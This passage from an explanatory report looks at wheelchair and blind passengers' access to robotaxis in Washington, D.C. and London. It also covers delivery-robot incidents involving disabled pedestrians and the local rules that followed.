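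The revision also required the department to eliminate the gap in waiting times between wheelchair users and other passengers, in taxis and ride-hailing as well as robotaxis. That would have helped people sooner than any new vehicle if the department enforced it more firmly than the taxi quota.

None of this took effect, because the committee killed the bill on November 12, three days after the date on the revised text (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Jobs had become a central issue, so the defeat should not be read as a verdict on wheelchair access. In October, Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, called it "irresponsible" to rush the legalization of automated vehicles when so many workers could lose their jobs, according to the local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026, *JLG*). Unfinished bills lapse when the council's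 two-year term ends at the close of 2026, so supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

### The for-hire bill

Brianne Nadeau, who chairs a different committee, introduced B26-0818, the For-Hire Passenger Service Reform Act, in September. The bill would put taxis and ride-hailing under similar rules. According to *Bill to protect ride-hailing drivers and passengers gets first hearing* (Dunford, 2026), it would also make sure those rules cover automated vehicles on prearranged rides. If the bill passes and a later council allows robotaxis, their operators would already have duties to wheelchair users.

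The council has passed the bill once and expects to take its final vote on December 15, according to Davidson (2026), in *AAPD and DREDF Welcome D.C. Council’s First Vote on For-Hire Transportation Accessibility*, a statement by two national disability organizations that support it. Under the bill:

- companies must offer accessible rides in the same app as their other rides, including tracking and payment;
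- companies that miss the service standards may face fines for long delays and a penalty for each accessible trip they fail to complete;
- drivers and companies may not refuse wheelchair users or service animals, or charge extra for accommodating a disability;
- a 25-cent surcharge on every trip in an inaccessible vehicle goes into a fund for accessible vehicles, drivers and subsidized rides.

The 25-cent surcharge on each for-hire trip could raise around $14 million a year, compared with the $500,000 a year that the city has budgeted for its recent accessible-taxi pilots. Taxis made 243,015 trips in March 2026, and if that was 5 percent of all for-hire trips, the total that month was about 4.9 million. The 5 percent share is rough, but even half the estimated revenue would be a large increase.

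The bill focuses on whether wheelchair users get a ride, regardless of which vehicle provides it. The Department of For-Hire Vehicles had asked for this approach in February, because a company can own plenty of accessible cars and still leave people waiting. The department proposed that companies complete 90 percent of requests, with a maximum wait of 20 minutes. A robotaxi company could meet such a standard with human-driven vans without ever building an accessible robotaxi, so the bill leaves part of the dispute over B26-0684 unresolved.

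### Would a launch make anyone worse off?

The simplest argument for launching is that blind people would gain and wheelchair users would be no worse off. Economists call a change that helps some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, and such changes are hard to object to. Stanley would have a car that doesn't drive off because of her dog, and Mack would still have the same poor taxi and paratransit service.

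The trip data cast doubt on whether Mack would keep the same taxis. In March 2026, the average accessible taxi made 212 trips, of which only 23, or about 11 percent, were for wheelchair users. Fares from the other 189 helped pay for the van. Robotaxis would compete for those 189 trips, so they could drive accessible taxis out of business even if they never carried a wheelchair user.

The taxis' loss of business would depend heavily on the number of robotaxis. If all 800 that the November revision allowed were in service and each gave 20 rides a day, they would provide nearly 500,000 rides a month, or about 10 percent of the city's for-hire trips. If they drew passengers evenly from taxis and ride-hailing, each accessible taxi would lose about 21 trips a month. That would hurt its driver, but subsidies could make up for it. Losses would be larger, and subsidies might not cover them, if there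 were several thousand robotaxis or if the fleet worked mainly at the hotels and stations where taxis get much of their trade.

Robotaxis could also draw passengers away from Metro, whose stations and buses are all accessible to wheelchair users, according to the Department of For-Hire Vehicles' *Wheelchair Accessible Vehicle (WAV)*. To offset this, both versions of Allen's bill reserved half of the net revenue from robotaxis for public transit.

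The revision also set aside money for disabled passengers. If 800 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, which is a guess, the mileage charge would raise $3 million. After administrative costs, up to $750,000 a year would go to disabled people's transport at first, and up to $1.5 million later. The claim that nobody would lose is therefore much more believable if the launch is capped and pays into a fund than if it is unlimited and pays nothing into one.

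### The levelling-down objection

Supporters of an early launch can also argue that barring robotaxis until wheelchair users can ride would deprive blind people of a service they could use, while wheelchair users still could not ride. The bar would make the two groups more equal only by leaving blind people with less.

Philosophers call this levelling down. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit used it to set out an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, he argued, it must be in one way better when the better-off lose what they have, even if nobody gains. One of his examples was blinding the sighted so that they are no better off than the blind. Most people find it absurd to call that an improvement in any respect. In Washington, blind people would lose out if robotaxis had to wait until wheelchair users could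 ride.

Some egalitarians, including Larry Temkin in *Inequality* (1993), accept that a world where everyone is blind would be better in one respect than one where only some people are, because it would be more equal. But Temkin thought it would be far worse overall, because equality is not all that matters. By that reasoning, city officials could regret the gap in access between blind people and wheelchair users and still allow the robotaxis.

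The levelling-down objection is decisive only if waiting does nothing for wheelchair users. Mack and Case wanted a rule that would get them a ride, not one that held blind people back for the sake of equality. They had watched ride-hailing companies operate for more than a decade without such a rule. If making companies wait brings accessible robotaxis sooner or keeps accessible taxis in business, wheelchair users benefit, and the policy is no longer levelling down. It instead trades a benefit to blind people now for a benefit to wheelchair users later.

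D.C. probably could not get accessible robotaxis sooner by acting alone. The revision would have allowed 800 cars in the whole city, while Nevada has approved up to 7,000 for the Las Vegas area without requiring any to be accessible. A company shut out of Washington could put its cars elsewhere. A rule shared by many cities, or a federal one, would give manufacturers a much stronger reason to design for wheelchairs.

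A deadline after launch works differently, because by then companies have customers to lose. The 18-month clause would also have rewarded the first company to offer an accessible robotaxi. If Tesla put one into service, its competitors in D.C. would have had to buy or build their own soon afterward. But the deadline would be hard to enforce. In 2032 a company that had missed it could point to thousands of blind passengers who would be stranded if the city suspended its permit, and the council might well give it more time. The city could more easily use fines that rise every month, or a shrinking cap, than a threat to shut down the service.

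### Priority to the worst off

Parfit's priority view offers a way to care about badly-off people without valuing equality for its own sake. It holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", but that taking things away from the better-off does no good in itself.

Blind people and wheelchair users in Washington both get poor service, so benefits to either group should carry extra weight. Wheelchair users probably have a harder time getting on-demand rides, because a blind person can try another car if one driver refuses them, but someone in a power wheelchair cannot get into most cars.

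An invented example shows what this implies. Suppose a trip counts three times as much for a wheelchair user and twice as much for a blind person as for anyone else. A launch gives blind people 3,000 extra trips a month and others 10,000, while wheelchair users lose 500 because some accessible taxis close. The weighted result is

(3,000 × 2) + (10,000 × 1) − (500 × 3) = 14,500,

so the launch goes ahead. In fact, it would go ahead even if wheelchair users lost all 1,841 of their monthly taxi trips. To prevent that, each of their trips would have to count nearly nine times as much as a non-disabled passenger's.

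This result is uncomfortable, partly because it relies on counting trips. Parfit's view is about how well people's lives go, and the last available ride to a clinic matters more to a person's life than a slightly more convenient ride to a restaurant. Counting lost trips also understates the claim of people whom a city has served badly for years, because they already take few trips. But even with better measurements, adding up benefits allows many small gains to outweigh a few people's serious losses.

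### A guaranteed minimum of access

Karel Martens, a transport planner, argues instead in *Transport Justice* (2017) that a transport system is fair if it gives everyone enough access, under most circumstances, to the places they need to reach. People below that minimum have a claim on the government to improve their travel, while those above it may pay for better travel but have no comparable claim to public help. Martens bases this partly on the idea that people who did not know whether they would be disabled, or where they would live, would want insurance against being unable to get around.

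Under this theory, a city may allow robotaxis that only some people can use, and it has a reason to welcome them if they raise blind residents' access above the floor. The city must then raise wheelchair users' access above the floor too, and must not let the new service push more of them below it. It may serve wheelchair users with human-driven vans, because Martens is concerned with what people can reach, not the kind of vehicle that takes them there.

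Someone still has to set the minimum standard of service. The Department of For-Hire Vehicles has proposed that 90 percent of rides arrive within 20 minutes. That would be a big improvement for people who cannot get a taxi at night. But a person who commutes by taxi five days a week takes ten rides, and in a typical week one of them would miss the 20-minute limit, which few employers would tolerate for long.

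A minimum standard also allows unequal service. If robotaxis arrive in five minutes and accessible vans in 19, the vans meet the department's proposed limit. The November revision would have required the department to close the gap in waits, but slowing everyone else down would satisfy that rule, just as it would satisfy the equivalent-service test. Setting both a maximum wait for everyone and a limit on the difference between the two waits would avoid this.

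### What people are able to do

In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen gave a different answer. He argued that neither possessions nor happiness is a good measure of how well off people are, because a disabled person may need more resources than others to do the same things and may be cheerful anyway. He thought a better measure was people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. The first capability he mentioned was the ability to move about.

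On this approach, the number of robotaxis in a city is a poor measure of fairness, because people differ in what they can do with one. The same car that lets Stanley go out alone is no use to someone in a power wheelchair. Similarly, the American Foundation for the Blind testified that a drop-off point some way from the door may make the trip impossible for someone who cannot walk that far. The May bill's accessible app would have done little by this approach's standard, since a person who can book a ride but cannot board the car is no more able to travel.

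Sen left open which capabilities people are owed and how much of each. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list, and argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold on each item and may not offset a shortfall in one with a surplus of another. Her list includes being able to move freely from place to place, and also having the social conditions for self-respect and for being treated as an equal by others.

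Nussbaum would therefore ask more of the city than Martens does. A van that reliably takes wheelchair users everywhere they need to go might still fall short if using it humiliates them, for example by making them phone a special number while everyone else taps a button. But Nussbaum, like Martens, is concerned with a minimum, which is no reason to keep blind people below it while the city works on access for wheelchair users.

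### Whether a separate service can be equal

Some wheelchair users would object to a separate van even if it were as fast and cheap as a robotaxi. They would see the company as singling them out for a different vehicle while the public uses the new one, and would take that as a judgment about who belongs. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that equality is mainly about people relating to one another as equals, and only secondarily about how much each of them has. Equal waiting times alone would not meet that standard.

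Wheelchair vans serve a different purpose from racially segregated schools, which the U.S. Supreme Court held to be inherently unequal in 1954. Those schools existed to keep children apart, whereas the vans exist because some passengers need a ramp and often a person to fasten the straps. Some disabled people also prefer to have a driver. A van looks less like exclusion when it appears in the same app as the robotaxis and when people who could use a robotaxi are allowed to choose it too. B26-0818 would require the vans to be offered in the same app.

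While no accessible robotaxi exists, a company can honestly say that it sends wheelchair users a van because it has nothing better. If it still sends vans years after a competitor has introduced an accessible robotaxi, the remaining reason is money, and wheelchair users would be right to feel that the company does not think them worth the cost. The 18-month clause in the November revision reflected this difference.

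### Three options

The table shows the likely effects of three policies, assuming each is in force from 2028. "Cap and deadline" means the terms of the November revision.

| | Immediate launch, no limits | Launch with cap and deadline | No launch until accessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | Robotaxis at once, with the shortest waits | Robotaxis at once, but fewer of them | Continued refusals by drivers, perhaps into the 2030s |
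| People who stay in their wheelchairs | No robotaxi, with no date for one; accessible taxis may disappear | Robotaxis from 2032 at the latest, if the city enforces the deadline; some loss of taxis, partly offset by the fund | No robotaxi for now, but no new threat to taxis; access from the first day of service |
| Wheelchair users who can move to a car seat | Robotaxis at once, if they can load the chair | The same, but fewer of them | Ordinary taxis and ride-hailing |
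| Drivers of accessible taxis | Unlimited competition for the passengers who cover their costs | Competition from at most 800 cars | No new competition |

An immediate, unlimited launch helps blind people most, but it puts the accessible taxis at risk and sets no date for a better service for wheelchair users. The priority view could still justify it, as the invented example shows. Martens's and Nussbaum's views could not, unless the city first used other means to guarantee wheelchair users the minimum those views require.

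Waiting protects accessible taxis from one more competitor, but the benefit is small because those taxis carry wheelchair users on fewer than 2,000 trips a month and hardly ever at night. Blind people could go without robotaxis for many years, since the start date would depend on manufacturers and D.C. has little power to hurry them.

The capped launch looks like the fairest of the three, provided that wheelchair users do not have to wait until 2032 for any improvement. Allen's revision did little for them in the meantime beyond creating the fund and the instruction to close the gap in wait times. B26-0818 could supply much of what was missing by penalizing failed trips and funding vans, and it does not require a new kind of vehicle. If the council passes and enforces it, with the vote due on December 15, the next robotaxi bill will start from a much better position than the one that failed.

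## London: driverless taxi permits under the Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has set no vehicle standard and no date by which robotaxis must carry wheelchair users, though Washington's council debated such a date. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must consider what they could learn from a new service about older and disabled passengers, and its operator must publish reports on how it serves these passengers. These rules are largely untried, because Uber's automated rides in London still had drivers on board at the start of November 2026.

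### What the Act requires

Part 5 of the Act creates a permit for "automated passenger services", from robotaxis to automated buses. Section 87 contains both of the provisions on disabled passengers:

- before granting a permit, the minister must "have regard to" whether it is likely to improve understanding of how these services "should best be designed for, and provided to, older or disabled passengers";
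- every permit must require its holder to publish reports about the service, and in particular about the steps it takes to meet those passengers' needs.

The first duty is weak because ministers only have to consider whether a permit will teach anyone anything, and may still grant one that won't. It also concerns learning rather than access. A company whose cars cannot take a wheelchair could do well on this measure by running a careful trial with blind passengers. A company that copied a proven accessible service might do badly because there would be less left to learn. Ministers must also consider how their decisions affect equality, but this general duty does not guarantee that the cars will have ramps either.

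Under section 83, taxi, private hire and bus law does not apply to a vehicle while it operates under a permit. In London, people can hail a taxi, or black cab, in the street, but they must book a private hire car, such as an Uber, in advance. Every black cab must be wheelchair-accessible, but private hire cars need not be. The government expects most robotaxis to work like private hire cars, so in most cases section 83 removes no wheelchair requirement. But it prevents the city from introducing one for robotaxis through its ordinary licensing.

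### Who grants a permit in London

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licenses taxis and private hire cars, but national agencies make most of the decisions about automated services. The steps below follow the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

1. The Vehicle Certification Agency checks that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.
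2. The company applies for a permit to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which acts for the transport secretary.
3. DVSA asks TfL for consent. TfL has six weeks to answer yes or no. If it does not answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.
4. DVSA consults any traffic authorities and emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially.
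5. If TfL has consented, DVSA decides whether to grant the permit and on what conditions.
6. DVSA then monitors the service and enforces the conditions.

TfL therefore has a veto, but it cannot formally make its consent conditional on the company adding wheelchair-accessible vans. It has to negotiate for those vans before DVSA sends the request. The Act does not limit TfL's grounds for refusal, so poor wheelchair access could be one.

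A company needs TfL's consent, and needs it again to add vehicles later. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) therefore slightly understates TfL's power when it describes consent as TfL's one opportunity to have a say. TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide but has given no date. The committee wants that guidance to require clear plans for accessibility. It also wants TfL to issue and withdraw permits itself and set fleet limits once the rest of the Act takes effect, which the government plans for late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

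The first step could also hold back accessible designs. Vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to be approved for now, because the approval rules are written for vehicles with a driver. The designer of a new accessible shuttle might want to use the driver's space for a wheelchair.

### What people asked for, and what the government adopted

The government consulted on the scheme between July and September 2025 and received 169 responses. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) summarizes 125 answers to a question about what companies should publish on older and disabled passengers. Respondents wanted figures on waiting times, disabled people's journeys and trips that used a ramp or lift. One local authority wanted to know how often automatic ramps worked. Others asked for complaint summaries, yearly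 targets, and evidence that disabled people's advice had changed the service.

The department made only one change to the regulations after the consultation, about information for emergency services. It used the answers on accessibility to develop guidance instead. It expects the published reports to cover basic numbers such as vehicles, miles and passenger journeys, and suggested they might include annual complaints by category. It has not committed to requiring separate waiting times or trip counts for wheelchair users.

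Applicants do have to submit an accessibility plan. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the guidance for companies, they should show:

- that disabled people can use the booking platform;
- how passengers can contact the operator;
- what happens in an emergency;
- how people with mobility difficulties get in and out;
- what provision there is for assistance dogs.

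Companies should also record and investigate every problem that a disabled passenger raises on these points. As with California's passenger safety plan, a company can describe all this without having any vehicle that can carry a passenger seated in a wheelchair.

The recommendations of the government's own accessibility advisers are harder to find. DPTAC, the official committee that advises ministers on disabled people's transport, lists advice on the passenger pilots in its work program but does not describe that advice there. In 2026 the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, set up a panel of ten accessibility specialists, including two current members of DPTAC, to advise on good practice and on what companies should report. The panel has no formal role in granting permits, its advice does not bind DVSA, and its members may not share its papers outside their own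 organisations. None of its recommendations appear to be public. The department published the guidance for companies on March 31, before the panel was due to start meeting, so it can influence only later versions.

### The cars on trial

In August 2026, TfL licensed Uber cars that use software from Wayve, a British company (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). According to the London Assembly, the approval covers up to 15 vehicles for a year, each with a licensed private hire driver at the wheel. Passengers have been able to book them since September 3, and the companies say more than 100,000 people have signed up. The Transport Committee reports that the automated vehicles on trial in London are not wheelchair-accessible, so none of these cars can carry passengers who stay in their wheelchairs.

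Uber launched this service without the new permit. Its cars run on ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver, according to Popa (2026) in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. The Act's reporting duty applies only to permit holders, so London's first automated taxi service does not have to publish anything under the Act about how it serves disabled passengers. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, attributes the delay in driverless service to technical problems and disputes within TfL and City Hall.

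The Department for Transport reports that some companies are considering optional "passenger assistants" on later services, who would help passengers but not drive. Several respondents opposed strict medical tests for this job, partly because many disabled people who cannot drive could do it. Others pointed out that wheelchairs are heavy. If the car has no ramp, an assistant could not help someone in a power wheelchair to board.

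### Why London could lose more than other cities

All London taxis are wheelchair accessible, so if robotaxis put 1,000 of them out of business, wheelchair users would lose 1,000 vehicles they could board. They would lose about 200 in a city where one taxi in five is accessible, the share Washington requires of its larger taxi companies. Wheelchair users in London can also hail any free cab instead of booking one of a few special vans, so they would lose some of their freedom to travel without planning.

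As in Washington, robotaxis could ruin the accessible taxi service just by taking the passengers who don't use wheelchairs, whose fares help fund it. Wheelchair users probably make up an even smaller share of each cab's trips in London, because their trips are spread across the whole taxi fleet.

Wheelchair users lose much less if robotaxis mostly replace private hire cars, which do not have to be accessible, than if they replace black cabs. That is plausible because people book robotaxis by app, but black cabs also compete for passengers who would otherwise use an app.

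Hina Bokhari, a member of the London Assembly, sees a threat to black cabs even from companies that carry wheelchair users. According to the trade news site TaxiPoint, she called the threat "massive" and cited claims that some operators abroad give these passengers free rides. Free rides would benefit the passengers who got them, but a company can withdraw the offer at any time, and by then there might be fewer black cabs. Deputy mayor Seb Dance replied that the opportunities of automation "as yet remain unproven" and pointed to the mayor's AI task force.

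### Campaigners' objections

*'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026) reports three main objections from campaigners and researchers. The first is about the safety of people outside the car. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer, says that detection software often mistakes wheelchairs for bicycles. This could be dangerous even when the car detects an obstacle, because wheelchairs and bicycles move differently, but only tests of pedestrian detection can show how often it leads to danger. The government answers that a vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" before it can carry passengers without a driver. That standard covers driving as a whole, and the published requirements set no separate pass mark for recognizing wheelchair users.

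The second objection is that disabled passengers would lose the driver's help. Rensa Gaunt, of the disability rights organisation Inclusion London, says that many disabled people rely on drivers to help them find the taxi, carry luggage or use the ramp. She fears a repeat of the railways, where operators cut staff and help became harder to get. But she also calls an end to drivers refusing guide dogs "an exciting prospect". Many disabled people in Washington took a similar position.

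Third, campaigners say that robotaxis distract from the need for accessible public transport, including station lifts. Rua-Mae Williams, a researcher at Purdue University in Indiana, calls this the "disability diversion", in which supporters answer criticism of the technology by saying it will rescue disabled people. Williams accepts that the cars can improve access, but says this is partly because governments made the wrong choices about public transport.

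This objection is stronger as a complaint about political attention than about money. If Wayve's investors did not fund the company, they would not spend that money on lifts instead. The government has helped fund earlier British trials, but the campaigners do not show that this money came out of budgets for accessible stations. Better public transport would also leave some trips unserved, and Williams notes that some people would still need a taxi to reach the station.

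Companies respond by citing blind and partially sighted people who enjoy the rides, and the government says that automated services can widen disabled people's travel choices. Evidence from US cities supports both claims for many blind passengers, but it does not show who will operate the ramp, which was Gaunt's question.

### What the reports could teach

There is a reasonable case for learning more before setting a strict accessibility standard. As in Washington, a strict standard today would keep out every driverless car, including those that blind people could use. An early standard can also write the wrong measurements into law, as happened with the American minimum for a wheelchair space.

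Waymo's wheelchair service in California is hard to judge because information is missing, and good reports could provide some of the same information for London. If companies had to publish how many people asked for an accessible vehicle, how many got one and how long they waited, TfL could compare those waits with other passengers' waits. Reports could also show how often cars dropped blind passengers off in the wrong place.

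If a fleet has no ramps, wheelchair users who know they cannot board will not book, and people who never book rarely complain. A report with no complaints from wheelchair users might therefore describe either an excellent service or one that excluded them completely. To tell the difference, DVSA would need figures for unmet requests and surveys of people who do not use the service.

First permits will last about 12 to 18 months, and a company must apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. A company with a 12-month permit must therefore apply between months six and ten, before its first annual report would be due. DVSA could wait for the report, since the old permit stays valid while it decides. With an 18-month permit, the application window opens at month 12, just as the first report should arrive.

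### If a report shows poor access

A company that publishes an honest report of poor access has done what the Act requires. The draft *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* lists the grounds on which the transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw a permit against the holder's wishes. They include unsafe vehicles, repeated traffic offences and serious disruption to traffic, but not poor access. Poor access can still be a ground if it means the company has broken a permit condition or an undertaking, or has failed to meet a "material statement of expectation" in its application.

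This gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one company states in its plan that wheelchair users will wait no more than 15 minutes for a van, then reports an average wait of 25. DVSA could act against it. A second company promises only to give wheelchair users the telephone numbers of taxi firms, and does so. It has met its stated expectation, although it serves wheelchair users worse than the first.

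The Act provides for fines when a company breaches its permit conditions, but that section had not taken effect when the rest of the permit scheme did on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Until it does, DVSA's main formal powers are to change, suspend or withdraw the permit. As with Washington's proposed deadline, officials may hesitate to suspend a service that blind passengers rely on.

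TfL can strengthen the scheme without a new law. Before the formal request for consent, it could tell companies that it will refuse unless their applications include a wheelchair service with a stated maximum wait. If a company broke that commitment, DVSA would have grounds to act. TfL would have to rely on DVSA for enforcement, but could refuse consent the next time the company wanted more cars. DVSA could also impose the requirement directly as a permit condition.

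Whether this is enough depends on how large the fleets become. TRL warns that accessibility often lags behind rapid deployment, and gives the example of electric-vehicle chargers, which needed expensive changes because their designers had not considered disabled drivers. Waiting for evidence does little harm while only 15 cars are on trial, but if the companies had already bought thousands of vehicles without ramps, they would resist replacing them.

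London's taxis are good evidence for a vehicle standard. The whole fleet is accessible because the city made access a condition of the licence, and a yearly report on ramps is unlikely to have achieved that. Unlike black cabs, driverless taxis have no driver to put out the ramp and secure the wheelchair. But the government could already require robotaxi companies to provide staffed accessible vehicles alongside their driverless cars, and it would be sensible to do so before granting permits for large fleets or for the full five years the regulations allow.

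## Delivery robots and the detection of wheelchair users on the street

Pedestrians who choose not to book robotaxis still have to share the street with automated machines. Some of the best-documented encounters between disabled pedestrians and these machines involve delivery robots, the small wheeled boxes that carry restaurant orders along the sidewalk.

### Pittsburgh, October 2019

Emily Ackerman, then a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, uses a power wheelchair. On October 21, 2019, she was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, behind a crowd of other pedestrians. On the far side, a Starship Technologies robot was sitting in the curb ramp, the short slope that joins the road to the sidewalk. She expected it to move before she got there. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the robot was perhaps three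 inches from the edge and did not move as the walk signal ran out. Her essay for CityLab (2019) adds that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She drove her wheelchair up the curb beside the ramp, which jolts her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

Starship changed its explanation within a day. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) quotes a spokesman who apologized and blamed a mapping error at that intersection, since the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp. After reviewing the robot's video, the company issued a second statement with no apology. It said Ackerman had been able to travel past the robot "without stopping", according to Moss in *Food robot testing has resumed*.

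The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Ackerman says she never claimed she failed to get around the robot. The accounts differ on whether she had to stop in the road. The second statement did not deny that the robot was in the ramp, and Starship still changed its map to leave more room at that corner. The video may well show her reaching the sidewalk, but that does not mean her route was safe.

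The university paused testing within two hours of Ackerman's first tweet about the incident and resumed it four days later with human supervision. Two other wheelchair users had trouble with the robots that month. On the day of Ackerman's encounter, Heather Tomko could not get past one in the middle of a sidewalk. The Spoon reports that Alisa Grishman said one had blocked her earlier in October.

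Blind people have had the same problem. Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer, was walking with her guide dog when a robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose. Girma (2020) writes that she hoped it would identify a pedestrian and roll away, but it did not move.

### West Hollywood, September 2025

On September 12, 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot kept moving into the path of Mark Chaney, a man with cerebral palsy who was riding his mobility scooter home. In Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, Chaney says that when he passed the robot, it cut him off and stopped, his scooter hit it from behind, and it then backed into him. His video of the encounter drew more than 26 million views in less than two weeks, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

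Serve accepts much of this account. It said a system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead put the robot in Chaney's way. The robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its "fail-safe state". *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the company denies the robot reversed.

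Two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor can sort it out with a glance or a word, but Serve's robot had only its forecast of where Chaney would go. The robot then created a second hazard by stopping completely. *When Stopping Fails* argues that automated vehicles treat stopping as the safe response to uncertainty even when it endangers other people. A scooter travelling at 4 mph covers nearly six feet in a second, and Chaney was accelerating to get around the robot. He uses crutches for short distances and said the jolt could have made him fall if he had been on them.

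Chaney asked Serve to set up a council of disabled advisers, and the company has promised one. He received death threats, and some commenters accused him of staging the collision. Ackerman had a similar experience in 2019, when one message told her to come back when she was in the hospital. Such abuse may make other disabled people hesitate to report an incident publicly.

### When a wheelchair and a robot meet

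Starship designs its robots to be about as wide as an average person's shoulders, or roughly 22 inches. In the study of 495 wheelchair and scooter users mentioned earlier, a space had to be 33 inches wide to fit 95 percent of the devices. If the robot keeps to one edge, the sidewalk must be at least 22 + 33 = 55 inches wide for a wheelchair or scooter of that width to pass. If the robot stops in the middle, the sidewalk needs 33 inches on each side of it, or 22 + (2 × 33) = 88 inches.

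| Clear width of sidewalk | Space beside a robot at the edge | Space on each side of a robot in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 48 inches | 26 inches | 13 inches |
| 60 inches | 38 inches | 19 inches |
| 96 inches | 74 inches | 37 inches |

Federal accessibility guidelines for public sidewalks call for a clear path at least 48 inches wide, with a 60-inch passing space at least every 200 feet. Where the path is only 48 inches wide, a 33-inch wheelchair could not pass the robot. Trash cans, signs and snow can narrow a wider sidewalk to 48 inches.

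When a delivery robot and a wheelchair user meet on a sidewalk too narrow for them to pass, one of them has to back up. The wheelchair user cannot step off the curb to make way and may have to reverse to the last driveway without a clear view behind. The robot can reverse more easily, but its software has to recognize the problem, or a remote employee has to take over. Tu reports in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on a delivery-robot pilot, once saw two robots in Miami block each other until one backed out.

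Blocking a curb ramp is worse because the person waiting at the bottom is in the road. A robot on a 48-inch-wide ramp leaves at most 26 inches clear. Starship had its robots wait behind the ramp instead, but a wheelchair user needs the flat area at the top to turn onto the sidewalk. A robot can wait to one side on a wide corner, but may not have room to do so on a narrow one. Ackerman told The Pitt News that she did not know whether any waiting place would avoid the problem.

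David Rodriguez, co-founder of the delivery company Robot.com, told Tu that robots should stay off any sidewalk where they cannot pass a wheelchair. He declined to give a minimum width. The sidewalk would have to be 55 inches wide, plus some margin for steering, for a 22-inch-wide robot that always kept to the edge.

### Permits, pauses and penalties

Pennsylvania legalized delivery robots in October 2020, a year after Ackerman's encounter. The law allows robots of up to 550 pounds and classifies them as pedestrians. At a hearing on the bill, a state representative cited Ackerman's experience and asked how the robots would affect disabled people. The representative was told that the state hoped local governments would ask companies for plans to keep accessible areas clear. But Bennett and colleagues point out that local governments could not override the state's policy.

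Other places started with tighter rules. San Francisco voted in 2017 to ban delivery robots from most sidewalks and issued its first testing permit in 2019, according to The Robot Report. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center notes that the United States still has no uniform policy on the robots.

Disputes over delivery robots have increased as the fleets have grown. Serve had 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighborhoods by May 2026, up from two neighborhoods in 2023, according to Fisher (2026), in *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*. Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, paused robot deliveries while it considered rules, though its mayor called the moratorium "a knee-jerk reaction" and said restaurants liked the robots, Restaurant Business reports. In November 2026, Miami-Dade County was considering speed limits and restrictions on idling and on where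 robots may go, according to Cabrera (2026), in *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*. A ban on idling in curb ramps would have helped Ackerman, but a speed limit would not have, because the robot in her path was not moving.

Serve and Coco Robotics run about 100 delivery robots in Chicago under a pilot that ends in May 2027 unless the city council renews it. The companies told CBS News that their robots cannot exceed 5 mph. Their permits require the companies to report injuries. In December 2025 the city added a category for robot complaints to its 311 non-emergency service, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. City staff also review monthly reports from both companies. A resident, Josh Robertson, started a petition for the city to pause the program until it releases data on safety and accessibility,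 WBEZ reports.

One alderman has refused any expansion of sidewalk robots in his ward after surveying residents, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). Such a cap reduces how often people meet a robot, but it cannot prevent a bad encounter with the robots that remain, and it may not stop them from bunching together. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a morning when several Coco robots rerouted at once while leaving their station and clogged a sidewalk, for which the company apologized.

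West Hollywood has gone further in charging companies for the space they use. It banned robots from substandard sidewalks in 2021, according to WEHOonline (2024). Since January 2026 it has charged annual fees, with penalties for violating disability law or leaving the permitted area. It also takes $4 a day of each robot's advertising revenue, or up to $1,460 a year. The money goes to a fund for accessibility improvements, which a city report estimated could receive $40,000 to $80,000 a year. That would pay for only a handful of new curb ramps, which can easily cost several thousand dollars each, so the penalties may matter more if the city enforces them.

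In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge told Tu that complaints are infrequent. This is mildly reassuring, but complaint counts exclude people who did not know whom to call and those who changed their route to avoid the robots. To compare cities, officials would also need to know how far the robots travel and how many complaints come from disabled people.

### Deliveries and sidewalk maps

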